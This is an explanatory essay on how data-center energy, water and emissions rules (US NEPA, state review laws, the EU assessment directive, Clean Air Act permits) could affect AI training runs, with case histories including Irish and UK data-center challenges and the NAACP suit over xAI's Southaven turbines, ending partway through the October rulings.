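# Environmental law as a way to reach AI training: data-center energy, water and emissions rules and the problem of pretext

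## How does a training run become visible to environmental law?

Environmental law regulates buildings and machines by what they take from their surroundings and what they release into them. A data center, meaning a building or campus of computers with its power and cooling equipment, draws electricity, usually consumes water, and sometimes burns gas on site. It therefore falls under many of the same statutes as a factory or a power station. These statutes matter to artificial intelligence because companies train their most capable models in very large data centers. An authority that delays or refuses such a building restricts the computation planned for it, even if no official has considered AI. How much control these laws give over AI depends partly on engineering, but whether officials may use them for that purpose is a legal question.

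### Training and inference

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, often lasting weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The chips repeatedly pass data through a network of adjustable numbers, changing those numbers slightly to improve the network's output. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. A recent frontier run takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

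Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. A single chatbot answer takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations on Ostrovsky's figures, so one frontier training run takes as many operations as about a trillion answers. Around a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so their answers together require a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development.

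Most of the research half goes to experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models that are never released, rather than to the final runs that produce named models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared company spending with the estimated cost of released models. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If OpenAI's share stayed the same in 2025, the final runs behind its released models used about a twentieth of its total computing that year.

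Epoch AI notes in its database of sites that companies may use one data center to experiment on, train and deploy models. A data center's owner may not be the developer of the models trained there. SpaceX, for example, rents out part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Training now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes many attempted answers, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model toward the better ones. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy this used for Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the larger reasoning model, writing the attempts took 87 percent of the energy used in the training stages specific to that model, and the machines doing it worked exactly as they would when serving customers. An inspector reading the electricity meter would struggle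 to tell this part of training from serving customers. Fast swings in power draw would not distinguish them either, since the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* attributes such swings to both training and model use.

### Power, energy and water

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, measured in megawatts (MW) for large sites. The energy a large site uses over weeks is measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electrical power drawn by the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. In September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 MW. By November 6 the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third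 at about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Epoch AI's figures are estimates of capacity, not measurements of actual use. By its own estimate, about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its researchers count cooling units on satellite images, multiply known numbers of chips by the power each needs, and read permit files. Some of what outsiders know about frontier AI sites therefore already comes from the permit process.

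Figures for single training runs are scarcer. The largest run with a detailed public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 310 GWh, as much as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, counting all energy, not only electricity. Colossus 2 would use that much in about two weeks at three-quarters load. The estimate starts from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips at 700 watts each, multiplies by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that the machines averaged three-quarters of their peak draw. The chip-hours are based on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Later frontier runs are probably larger, but most commercial developers publish no energy figures for them. Şimşek says in *Information is Physical*, a working paper on AI's environmental costs, that this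 lack of figures rules out independent assessment.

Open projects report much smaller numbers. Olmo 3's final runs used about 1.9 GWh, while its whole development, including experiments and failed runs, used about 12.3 GWh. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports roughly 5 GWh for the original main training of the Swiss model Apertus and 1.1 GWh for a later update. The Apertus figures cover only the chip modules' power, not the building's overhead, so a regulator would have to adjust them before comparing them with the Grok 4 estimate. Anyone drafting a reporting duty would have to decide which stages of development count and where in the building to measure.

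Water is an even harder case. The Grok 4 estimate is about 750 million liters, but roughly three-quarters of that comes from multiplying the run's electricity use by 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, an average for data centers in general. The rest is water consumed in generating power from natural gas. Olmo 3's developers trained in a Texas facility with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water, and counted no on-site cooling water. Their total of 15.9 million liters was consumed elsewhere, nearly all of it in power generation. If xAI had cooled its chips the same way, Epoch AI's method would give Grok 4 about 185 million liters for the same amount of computation.

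Curtin (2026) points out in *Data Center Resource Consumption, Policy Priorities, and Regulatory Intervention* that cooling without evaporating water often uses more electricity. A developer who faces a strict water rule can therefore often comply by using more electricity instead. Curtin also reports that US data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, or 0.015 percent of national water use. But the effects are concentrated in particular places, and about two-thirds of the new sites under development in 2022 were in areas of high water stress, so the legal trouble for a data center tends to be local.

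### From energy to computation

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference lies in the chips. An approximate formula connects the two quantities:

FLOP = joules × chip operations per joule × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training and less for reinforcement learning.

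A site that draws 100 MW for 90 days (2,160 hours) uses 216 GWh, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules.

The H100, the older chip in this comparison, performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same figure. But only part of the site's electricity reaches the chips. With the Grok 4 allowances for other hardware, cooling and load, each H100 accounts for about 1,280 watts at the site's meter, which lowers the figure to 7.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule.

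Abilene offers a rough value for current chips. Epoch AI projected that on November 1, 2026, the site would have the computing power of about one million H100s, with an IT power of about 824 MW. That is about 824 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,420 watts for a real H100 and its supporting hardware. With the same allowances for cooling and load, the figure at the meter is about 740 watts.

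| 216 GWh of site electricity | H100 | Current chips (Abilene) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule at the meter | 7.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| FLOP at full speed | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| FLOP at 30 percent utilization | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The newer machines can do about 70 percent more computation with the same electricity. In Epoch AI's longer-term trend, the efficiency of leading chips improves by 40 percent a year, which would about double the computation per megawatt-hour in two years. A limit on a site's megawatt-hours therefore also limits training, but it allows more computation each year unless it is lowered.

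The formula gives only a rough estimate of a run's total computation. For Grok 4's 310 GWh, it gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 percent utilization, while Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶. The two figures agree only if xAI reached nearly 60 percent utilization or used less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform faster. An official who had only the electricity bill might be wrong by a factor of two or more, even if the whole bill paid for one run, which is unlikely.

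### Before, during and after

Public authorities can act on a data center at three points in its life. Before construction, they can demand an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's likely environmental effects that the law requires before a public body approves the project. A moratorium, a temporary legal halt on permits or construction for a whole class of projects, also works mainly at this stage. Authorities have the most leverage at this point because the developer cannot yet use the site, but they know the least about training. They have plans for halls, substations and cooling plant, but the models that will be trained there may not even have been proposed. Curtin adds that assessments, where the law requires them at all, rarely account for the combined effect of several developments. This gap is serious in a state like Virginia, where data centers took about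 26 percent of the electricity supply in 2023.

Once the site is running, permits govern particular equipment and flows, such as a turbine's exhaust or the water from a well. The link to a training run can be quite direct, since an order to switch off a site's generators would interrupt its computing, including any training. xAI powered Colossus 1, where it trained Grok 4, with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found a spike in nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, in nearby Memphis neighborhoods. The turbines at Colossus 2 have since led to a lawsuit. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, so an authority that waits for complaints may not act until the machines are already running.

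Reporting comes after a training run, too late to stop it. The European Union, for example, requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report energy and water data. A yearly total for a building does not separate a 90-day run from inference done there in the same year, but it can still give lawmakers and neighbors facts they would otherwise lack. Şimşek wants to go further, with standard reporting over the whole life cycle of AI infrastructure and impact assessments before a company deploys a system. Such an assessment would at least concern a particular AI system, but it too would come after the training.

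Individual buildings are an awkward unit for anyone interested in a model, because a site can hold many training runs and developers can spread a single run over several sites. Ostrovsky expects that developers who need more power than one plant can supply could link distant data centers by fiber-optic cable, in which case each local authority would deal with only part of the run.

### Footprint rules and pretext

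The laws described so far are footprint rules, meaning legal duties that depend on a facility's energy, water, emissions or land use, and not on what it computes. Two sites with the same turbines and wells have the same duties, even if one streams films and the other trains a model that could help users build weapons.

Someone worried about AI safety might still turn to environmental rules where no law limits training directly. Officials there can't refuse a training run because the model may be dangerous, but they can refuse a building, set conditions on a turbine or demand a study, and courts already hear disputes about those decisions. Frontier training also needs sites so large that researchers can measure them from orbit, whereas the size of a run and the abilities of the model are known mainly to the developer. Campaigners who object to a site will also find neighbors who oppose it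 for their own reasons, such as concern about their wells or electricity bills.

That last advantage carries a legal risk. A pretext is a stated reason that hides an official's actual reason for acting. Suppose a county board refuses water to a data center and writes that the aquifer is too low, while its members' emails discuss only the danger of superintelligent machines. If the aquifer is full, the stated reason is a pretext. If the aquifer is too low, the stated reason is sound and the board might have refused even without the worry about AI, which makes the case much harder. Officials who care about both the water and the machines would fall somewhere between.

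The term "pretext" applies to the board, not to the resident who asked it to act. A resident may oppose a data center out of fear of AI and complain only about the water, but the board can still decide honestly based on the state of the aquifer. There is also no pretext if the board openly gives AI safety as its reason, though it must then show that the water statute allows a refusal on that ground.

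## What can an environmental impact assessment stop?

A county board will often use an environmental impact assessment to learn the state of an aquifer before it approves a data center. The process starts when a developer asks a public body for an approval. Officials check whether the law covers the project. In doubtful cases, they do a short preliminary study, called screening, to judge whether the project's effects are likely to be significant. If they are, the developer or the agency writes a full study and the public comments on it. The public body then decides whether to grant the approval, and people with a sufficient legal interest can ask a court to review the decision.

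An environmental impact assessment cannot stop a data center by itself. An authority must use its power to refuse the project, a judge must cancel an approval that rested on a poor study, or the developer must give up during the delay. Which of these is realistic depends heavily on the country.

### Federal decisions in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies only to major federal actions. A federal agency must be building the project, paying for it, providing land or issuing a permit. A company that builds on private land, buys power from the local utility and gets its permits from state and local offices may never meet that condition. Song (2026), in *Ground Truth*, found no federal money, land or project-specific approval that would clearly bring xAI's $20 billion project in Southaven, Mississippi, under NEPA.

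For a federal action, the agency first checks whether a categorical exclusion applies. These exclusions cover types of action that normally have no significant effect. If none applies and the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full environmental impact statement. Since 2023 Congress has limited most statements to 150 pages and two years. The agency must ask for public comment when it announces the statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality used to set common rules for the later stages, but it has rescinded them (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025), and practice now varies between agencies.

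The agency can then approve the project no matter how bad the findings are. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), a dispute about a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency that wants to refuse a data center needs authority from another statute, such as the law under which it leases the land. Opponents have therefore used NEPA mainly to delay projects, hoping that a judge would cancel an approval until the agency had studied the effects properly.

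Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025) greatly weakened that hope. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had studied the line itself but had not fully analyzed the extra drilling at one end and the refining at the other. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval because it considered those effects foreseeable. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that an agency has to study the project in front of it, and that courts should defer to its choice about whether to analyze other projects that are separate in time and place. Five justices joined the opinion. The other three agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have refused the line because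 of the oil it would carry.

According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, the Court also reaffirmed that an agency need not analyze effects it has no authority to prevent. It said, too, that a judge does not always have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects a defective study. Construction of a data center could therefore continue even after its opponents win in court.

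After Seven County, a federal agency that approves a gas pipeline to a large training site can probably leave the site's water use out of its study if it treats the pipeline and the site as separate projects. An agency that leases land for the data center must study the data center, but it could leave out a new power station elsewhere on the grid. A power plant that a developer builds next door for one data center is a harder case, because the two are hardly separate in time or place.

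The Supreme Court has never ruled in favor of a NEPA challenge, as the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points out. Lower courts gave the law its power to block projects, and the Supreme Court has now instructed them to defer to agencies.

The Trump administration also wants fewer data centers to need a federal study. In July 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which favors AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power. The order defines them by their use for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". It therefore makes the type of computation, rather than the environmental footprint, a reason to relax environmental review.

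The order directs agencies to create new categorical exclusions for work on these projects that normally has no significant environmental effect. It also creates a presumption that federal loans, grants or tax incentives worth less than half of a project's cost do not make it a federal action. NEPA contains no such percentage, so a court could reject the presumption. The order also offers developers federal land, which may bring more projects under NEPA because a lease of federal land is one of the statute's clearest triggers.

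By August 2026 agencies had carried out some of this program, according to *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a survey of data-center litigation by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The Army Corps of Engineers had added data centers to its nationwide permits, which let builders do limited work in wetlands and streams without an individual permit. Needing an individual permit is a common way for a private project to come under NEPA, so a developer who qualifies for a nationwide permit may avoid the NEPA study too. The survey lists changes to air and water rules but no new NEPA exclusion for data centers. Opponents may challenge the changes in court.

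A statute would be harder to challenge. Shenkman's *AI, Data Centers, and Permitting Reform* describes a bipartisan bill, the SPEED Act, that would narrow NEPA reviews, expand exclusions and restrict who can sue and when. The House passed it in December 2025, leaving the decision to the Senate.

### State laws that reach private projects

Many states have their own versions of NEPA, and some cover data centers even when no federal agency is involved. New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA) and the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) apply when a state or local body has to approve a private project. A town's vote on a site plan or a rezoning can be enough to trigger them.

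In New York, the developer fills in a form about the project's likely effects, and the agencies with authority over the project choose one among them to lead the review. Some projects are presumed to need a full environmental impact statement, including new facilities that disturb ten acres of land or use more than two million gallons of water a day. A large AI campus will usually disturb more than ten acres. If the lead agency expects a significant effect, it requires a draft statement, takes public comments for at least 30 days and issues a final version. Each approving body must then find in writing that the project avoids or minimizes environmental harm as far as practicable, consistent with social and economic considerations. It can impose conditions to meet that standard, or refuse the project if conditions would not be enough.

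A planning board needs evidence to refuse a project on environmental grounds. In WEOK Broadcasting v. Planning Board of Lloyd (1992), New York's highest court overturned a town's refusal of a radio transmitter. The board had objected to the effect on the view but had no substantial evidence to counter the applicant's studies. A board that refused a data center out of fear of AI, but cited harm to the aquifer without hydrological evidence, would probably lose in the same way, and the developer would not have to prove the board's motive. New York's 2026 pause, by contrast, does not depend on findings about a single site.

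California's law covers discretionary approvals, in which officials use their judgment, but exempts ministerial ones, in which they only check a plan against fixed standards. A data center may therefore avoid review if local zoning already allows it. Arnold & Porter list a Sierra Club suit against Imperial County among the claims that officials wrongly exempted parts of a data center project.

Where CEQA applies, opponents can force a full report if they have substantial evidence for a "fair argument" that the project may have a significant effect. They need only meet this low standard, even if the agency has good evidence the other way. The agency must then adopt any feasible alternatives or mitigation that would substantially reduce the significant effects. It can refuse the project to avoid those effects, but only with powers it already has under other laws, such as zoning. It can also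 approve a project that will still do significant harm if it explains in writing why specific benefits outweigh the damage. A city council that wants the tax revenue can therefore still get a data center built, after a study, some mitigation and perhaps a lawsuit.

State courts have decided few of these disputes. In June 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that a city had not supported its decision that a data center needed no full environmental impact statement, and it sent the matter back. The ruling is nonprecedential, so later courts need not follow it, and the city can still approve the project after more study. In Wisconsin the Sierra Club has sued over a review that allegedly left out connected facilities such as power generation. The issue resembles the one in Seven County, but a state court applying a state statute need not follow the Supreme Court's answer.

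### The European directive

In the European Union, Directive 2011/92, amended in 2014, requires an assessment before an authority approves a project likely to have significant environmental effects. Annex I lists projects that always need an assessment, and Annex II lists projects for which national authorities decide whether one is needed, through fixed thresholds or case by case. This decision is called screening. Neither annex names data centers, but authorities usually treat them as urban development or industrial estates, which are in Annex II, so most sites go through screening. The United Kingdom kept very similar rules when it left the EU.

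A data center with its own power plant may fall under Annex I, which includes combustion plants with a heat output of 300 MW or more. The threshold refers to heat from fuel, not to electricity:

heat output = electrical output ÷ efficiency

A gas plant running at 40 percent efficiency reaches 300 MW of heat when it generates 120 MW of electricity. The plans for a large data center near Ennis, in the west of Ireland, include a plant of that size. If the New Carlisle campus generated its 1,037 MW of IT power on site at the same efficiency, it would produce more than eight times the 300 MW threshold. But a European site of that size on grid power would normally stay in Annex II, and an authority could decide after screening that it needed no assessment.

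Screening officials consider the project's size, use of resources, pollution and location, and its combined effect with other projects. If they decide against an assessment, they must give reasons, including any features of the project that would prevent significant harm. If they require one, the developer writes the report and the public has at least 30 days to comment. The authority must take the results into account, but it can still approve the project. The EU's Court of Justice held in Leth v. Austria (2013) that the directive does not prohibit harmful projects or set rules for balancing environmental effects against other interests.

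European courts have been more willing than the US Supreme Court to count effects away from the site. *The Irish Case of Coyne v. An Bord Pleanála* (Accogli, 2026) analyzes a 2023 Irish High Court judgment on a data center in County Meath. After earlier objections, the developer had replaced a planned on-site gas plant with a connection to the national grid. Two neighbors then complained that the national planning board had not properly assessed the carbon dioxide from generating the electricity. The board replied that emissions at distant power stations were not an effect of the data center.

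The judge considered two earlier Irish rulings. The Supreme Court had held that the assessment of a cheese factory need not cover emissions from the cows that supply its milk, because the connection was too remote. The High Court had required the assessment of a peat-burning power station to include the extraction of the peat, because the two operations depended so closely on each other. The judge decided that emissions from a data center's electricity are an indirect effect, so the authority must identify and quantify them, but it does not have to work out their effect on the global climate. He found that the board had met this requirement and rejected every ground of the neighbors' challenge.

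The UK Supreme Court took a broader view than Seven County in Finch v. Surrey County Council, holding that an assessment of new oil wells had to include emissions from burning the oil. Both cases concerned what happens to crude oil after it leaves the project under review. For data centers, even the broader view mainly produces an estimate of carbon dioxide emissions, which depend on total electricity use and the source of the power.

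In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments, with further shortcuts for projects in strategic sectors. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before it becomes law. Its value to an AI developer would depend on whether a data center counted as strategic.

### What happened to contested data centers

The British government gave up one approval because of a mistake at the screening stage. The developer Greystoke wanted to build a 90 MW data center at Iver in Buckinghamshire, on previously developed land within London's protected Green Belt. Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved it in July 2025 after two local refusals. Officials had decided that the project needed no environmental impact assessment, partly because Greystoke had promised measures such as using low-carbon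 energy. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology, and the charity Global Action Plan challenged the approval in court.

In January 2026 the government's lawyers conceded that the decision contained a "serious logical error" (Local Government Lawyer, *Government concedes judicial review over "serious logical error" in data centre approval*, 2026). Officials had relied on the promised measures to avoid an assessment, but the permission did not require the developer to carry out all of them. The developer still contested the claim, and the court allowed the claim to proceed, according to Leigh Day (2026), the campaigners' solicitors. Kavanagh wrote in February that the permission would be quashed (*Greystoke London planning permission refused (again); legal precedent for others to watch?*, 2026).

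Quashing cancels a decision, but the authority can make the same decision again if it follows the proper process. Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* calls the concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U-turn". The government also made no admission about whether screening must cover the emissions from running the computers, the question that matters most for other sites. Foxglove is now preparing to challenge another approval granted without an assessment, at Houghton Regis in Bedfordshire, over its greenhouse gas emissions, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026).

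An official admission of error does not always overturn a permission. Waterford News & Star's *High Court rules that error over single bat should not stop €1.2bn* reports that Ireland's planning board conceded it had not adequately considered the effects on bats at Ennis, but the developer went to court to defend the permission. The judge let it stand, reasoning that a court should not cancel a decision over an error that did not affect the result, according to the Irish Examiner's *Error about single bat not enough to halt €1.2bn Ennis data centre*. At Iver, by contrast, the error concerned whether there should have been an assessment at all.

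The Ennis objectors returned with climate arguments, relying mainly on Ireland's Climate Act, which requires public bodies to act consistently with national climate plans as far as practicable. They argued that the planning board should have compared the project's emissions with what remained of the sector's national limit, and refused permission if the emissions exceeded it. The High Court rejected this argument in March 2026, as William Fry's *Data Centres, Climate Obligations, and Mathematical Argument Limitations* explains. It held that the board could choose from a range of lawful outcomes and take account of the developer's promise to buy renewable power. But the judge also said it was not obvious why such projects should "use the sky as an open sewer for free". He later refused the objectors leave to appeal, according to the Irish Examiner's *High Court dismisses appeal to challenge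 €1.6bn Ennis data centre*.

Irish objectors have done better before the planning board than in court. The board hears appeals on the merits and can refuse a project because it disagrees with the local council, while a judge looks only for legal errors. The Irish Examiner's *Planning permission for Dublin data centre denied following appeal* reports that the board rejected a gas-powered data center Equinix planned in Dublin because it was inconsistent with national climate ambitions, although the board's own inspector had recommended approval. In September 2026 a €1.5 billion project in Killala, County Mayo, lost its permission over climate concerns. It would have used about 50 MW on average, according to The University Times' *Data Centre Plans Overturned in Mayo* (2026).

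The novelist Sally Rooney, one of the Killala objectors, argued about emissions but also said that much of the activity inside data centers was pointless advertising, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). Her dislike of what the computers would do did not make her argument about emissions false. The developer had already moved the project once to find power, choosing Mayo because of electricity constraints around Dublin.

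Delay can stop a project even if the courts reject every challenge to it. Apple announced a data center at Athenry in County Galway in 2015 and had approval from the planning board by August 2016. Two residents went to court, partly because the board had approved one building when Apple's long-term plan showed eight. The High Court dismissed their case in October 2017, but Apple abandoned the site in May 2018 while an appeal was pending, blaming delays in the approval process. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2019. Frontier developers plan in months, so a similar delay could make them miss a whole generation of chips, although they can also move the work to another site.

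In Chile, an environmental assessment changed the design of a data center. Google had a 2020 environmental permit to build it in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, where residents objected to the amount of groundwater it would use for cooling. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced it would restart the permit process with air cooling. The residents protected the water, but the ruling did not limit the computing Google could do there.

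All of these sites were much smaller than the largest AI campuses. Their histories show that assessment law can delay a data center project, force a redesign, or occasionally end the project. They provide less evidence about a 1,000 MW project that a national government supports.

### Harm across borders

States also owe one another a duty to assess harm that may cross a border. In Pulp Mills (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about a mill on a shared river, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that general international law requires an assessment where an industrial project may cause significant cross-border harm, particularly to a shared resource. The court left the content of the assessment to national law. In 2015 it found that Costa Rica should have carried out such an assessment before building a road beside a river on its border with Nicaragua.

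The Espoo Convention of 1991 turns this general duty into a procedure in which the neighboring state receives notice and its public can comment. The EU and the United Kingdom are parties, but the United States is not. The convention's list of activities includes power stations with a heat output of at least 300 MW and schemes that take ten million cubic meters of groundwater a year, but not data centers. That volume is about 13 times the estimated water use of Grok 4's training, so a gas plant is more likely to trigger the procedure. A training site near a border could qualify if it ran on its own large turbines, but probably not if it used grid power.

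Carbon dioxide affects every country, wherever the site is. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and it treated the assessment of planned activities as part of that duty. Consider a site that draws 1,000 MW all year from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour:

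1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.4 tonnes = about 3.5 million tonnes a year

The site's yearly emissions are roughly 0.01 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions. A 90-day training run at 100 MW would account for about 86,000 tonnes. A government would struggle to call the site's yearly total trivial, but nobody could trace a particular flood abroad to one data center. The most likely result is the one the Irish court reached in Coyne, where the authority had to quantify the emissions but could still approve the project.

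Enforcement is weak in any case. Only states can bring disputes before the ICJ, and the United States, where the largest known training sites are, withdrew from the court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s. In Pulp Mills, the court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorizing the mill, but it declined to order the mill to close, and the mill kept running.

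## Can air, water or power permits shut down a training cluster?

Permits can have a more immediate effect than assessments. An operator who runs a turbine or a well without a required permit breaks the law. A court can then order the operator to shut it down, even in the middle of a training run.

The clearest test so far is NAACP v. X.AI, a case in the federal court for northern Mississippi. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued in April 2026 over gas turbines that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed in Southaven to power Colossus 2, just across the state line in Tennessee. The court has not decided whether the companies broke the law.

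### When a gas plant needs an air permit

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. In areas that officially meet the limits, such as the county around Southaven, anyone who wants to build a major source of pollution must first get a permit. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a plant like xAI's counts as major if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant in a year.

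To get the permit, a developer must use computer modeling to show that the plant will not push pollution above the federal limits. The state must let the public comment. The permit must also require the best available control technology, meaning the greatest cut in emissions that the permitting authority considers achievable after weighing the costs. The authority has up to a year to decide on a complete application, far longer than xAI has needed to build a data center.

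The 250 tons refer to potential emissions, roughly what the equipment would release if it ran at full capacity all year. The complaint covers 27 turbines that could together emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, gives their combined capacity as at least 495 MW. The averages are:

1,700 tons ÷ 27 = about 63 tons per turbine

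495 MW ÷ 27 = about 18 MW per turbine

Four such turbines, generating about 73 MW, would therefore exceed the threshold. Almost any frontier AI site that made its own power this way would need the permit. An operator can stay below 250 tons by fitting catalysts that remove most of the nitrogen oxides, or by accepting a binding limit on running hours. A site on grid power largely falls outside this program because it usually burns fuel only in backup generators.

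### The allegations and the trailer defense

The plaintiffs allege that the companies installed the 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit. The number grew after they sued. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop 33 turbines with the potential to emit 2,507 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Lin reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) that the dispute covered 69 turbines by October. Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the plaintiffs, put the potential emissions above 5,000 tons in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

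None of these figures is a measurement. xAI denies that the turbines have caused any breach of air standards and cites monitoring data and expert modeling, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). That dispute affects how urgently a court should act, but the duty to get a permit depends on potential emissions, not on whether the air has become worse.

xAI's main defense is that the turbines are mobile, because each one sits on a trailer. Federal rules treat many portable engines, such as the generators on building sites, as "nonroad engines". These engines have to meet emission standards for their type, but they do not need a permit for each site unless they stay in one place for more than 12 months. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would be exempt on these grounds, and the company argues that it relied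 on that view.

The plaintiffs answer that the Clean Air Act's definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine covered by the federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover large gas turbines, and they define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself and is not meant to move while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". On this reading, the turbines are not nonroad engines, even though they are on trailers.

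The EPA revised these standards in January 2026, creating a category for temporary turbines with its own emission limits but keeping them within the rules for stationary sources. In Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs' lawyers interpret this as confirming that large turbines need permits. However, the rule made no finding against xAI, and the EPA did not sue the company. In July the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, joined the government's effort to end the NAACP's case, as Kanu and Wittenberg report in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026).

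### The national-security motion

The NAACP's case is a citizen suit, a lawsuit in which private parties enforce a US environmental statute against a polluter. The plaintiffs must have a stake of their own, and the complaint describes, among others, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Plaintiffs must also warn the company, the state and the EPA 60 days before suing, as the NAACP did in February. The private suit cannot go ahead if the EPA or the state then brings its own case and pursues it diligently, which neither did here.

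On June 15 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), instead asked the court to let it join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss the case permanently. The Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in any citizen suit. The department argued that this right includes the power to end the suit, because private plaintiffs may not seek penalties that the government has chosen to forgo. It also argued that Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that because civil penalties in these cases go to the U.S. Treasury, a private group that pursues them over the government's objection is taking over the president's job.

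The Justice Department objected on military grounds, accusing the NAACP of trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *美司法部出手相助马斯克* (2026), the department said in its filing that a military version of xAI's chatbot Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, also told the court that the military would suffer if xAI could not keep improving Grok, an argument that covers training as well as inference. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, asked for dismissal too, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

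The government wanted to end this case for national security reasons, but the power it claimed would reach much further. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, notes that the government could use the same argument whenever a suit conflicted with federal priorities or a state regulator's judgment. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that nearly every major federal environmental statute allows citizen suits. If the argument succeeded, an administration that favored AI development could probably stop residents from enforcing most federal pollution law against data centers.

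### The October rulings

Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the motion by September, so the government treated her silence as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. xAI supported the appeal with a brief claiming that an injunction would make Grok "effectively cease to function". The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case because Brown had not yet decided anything.

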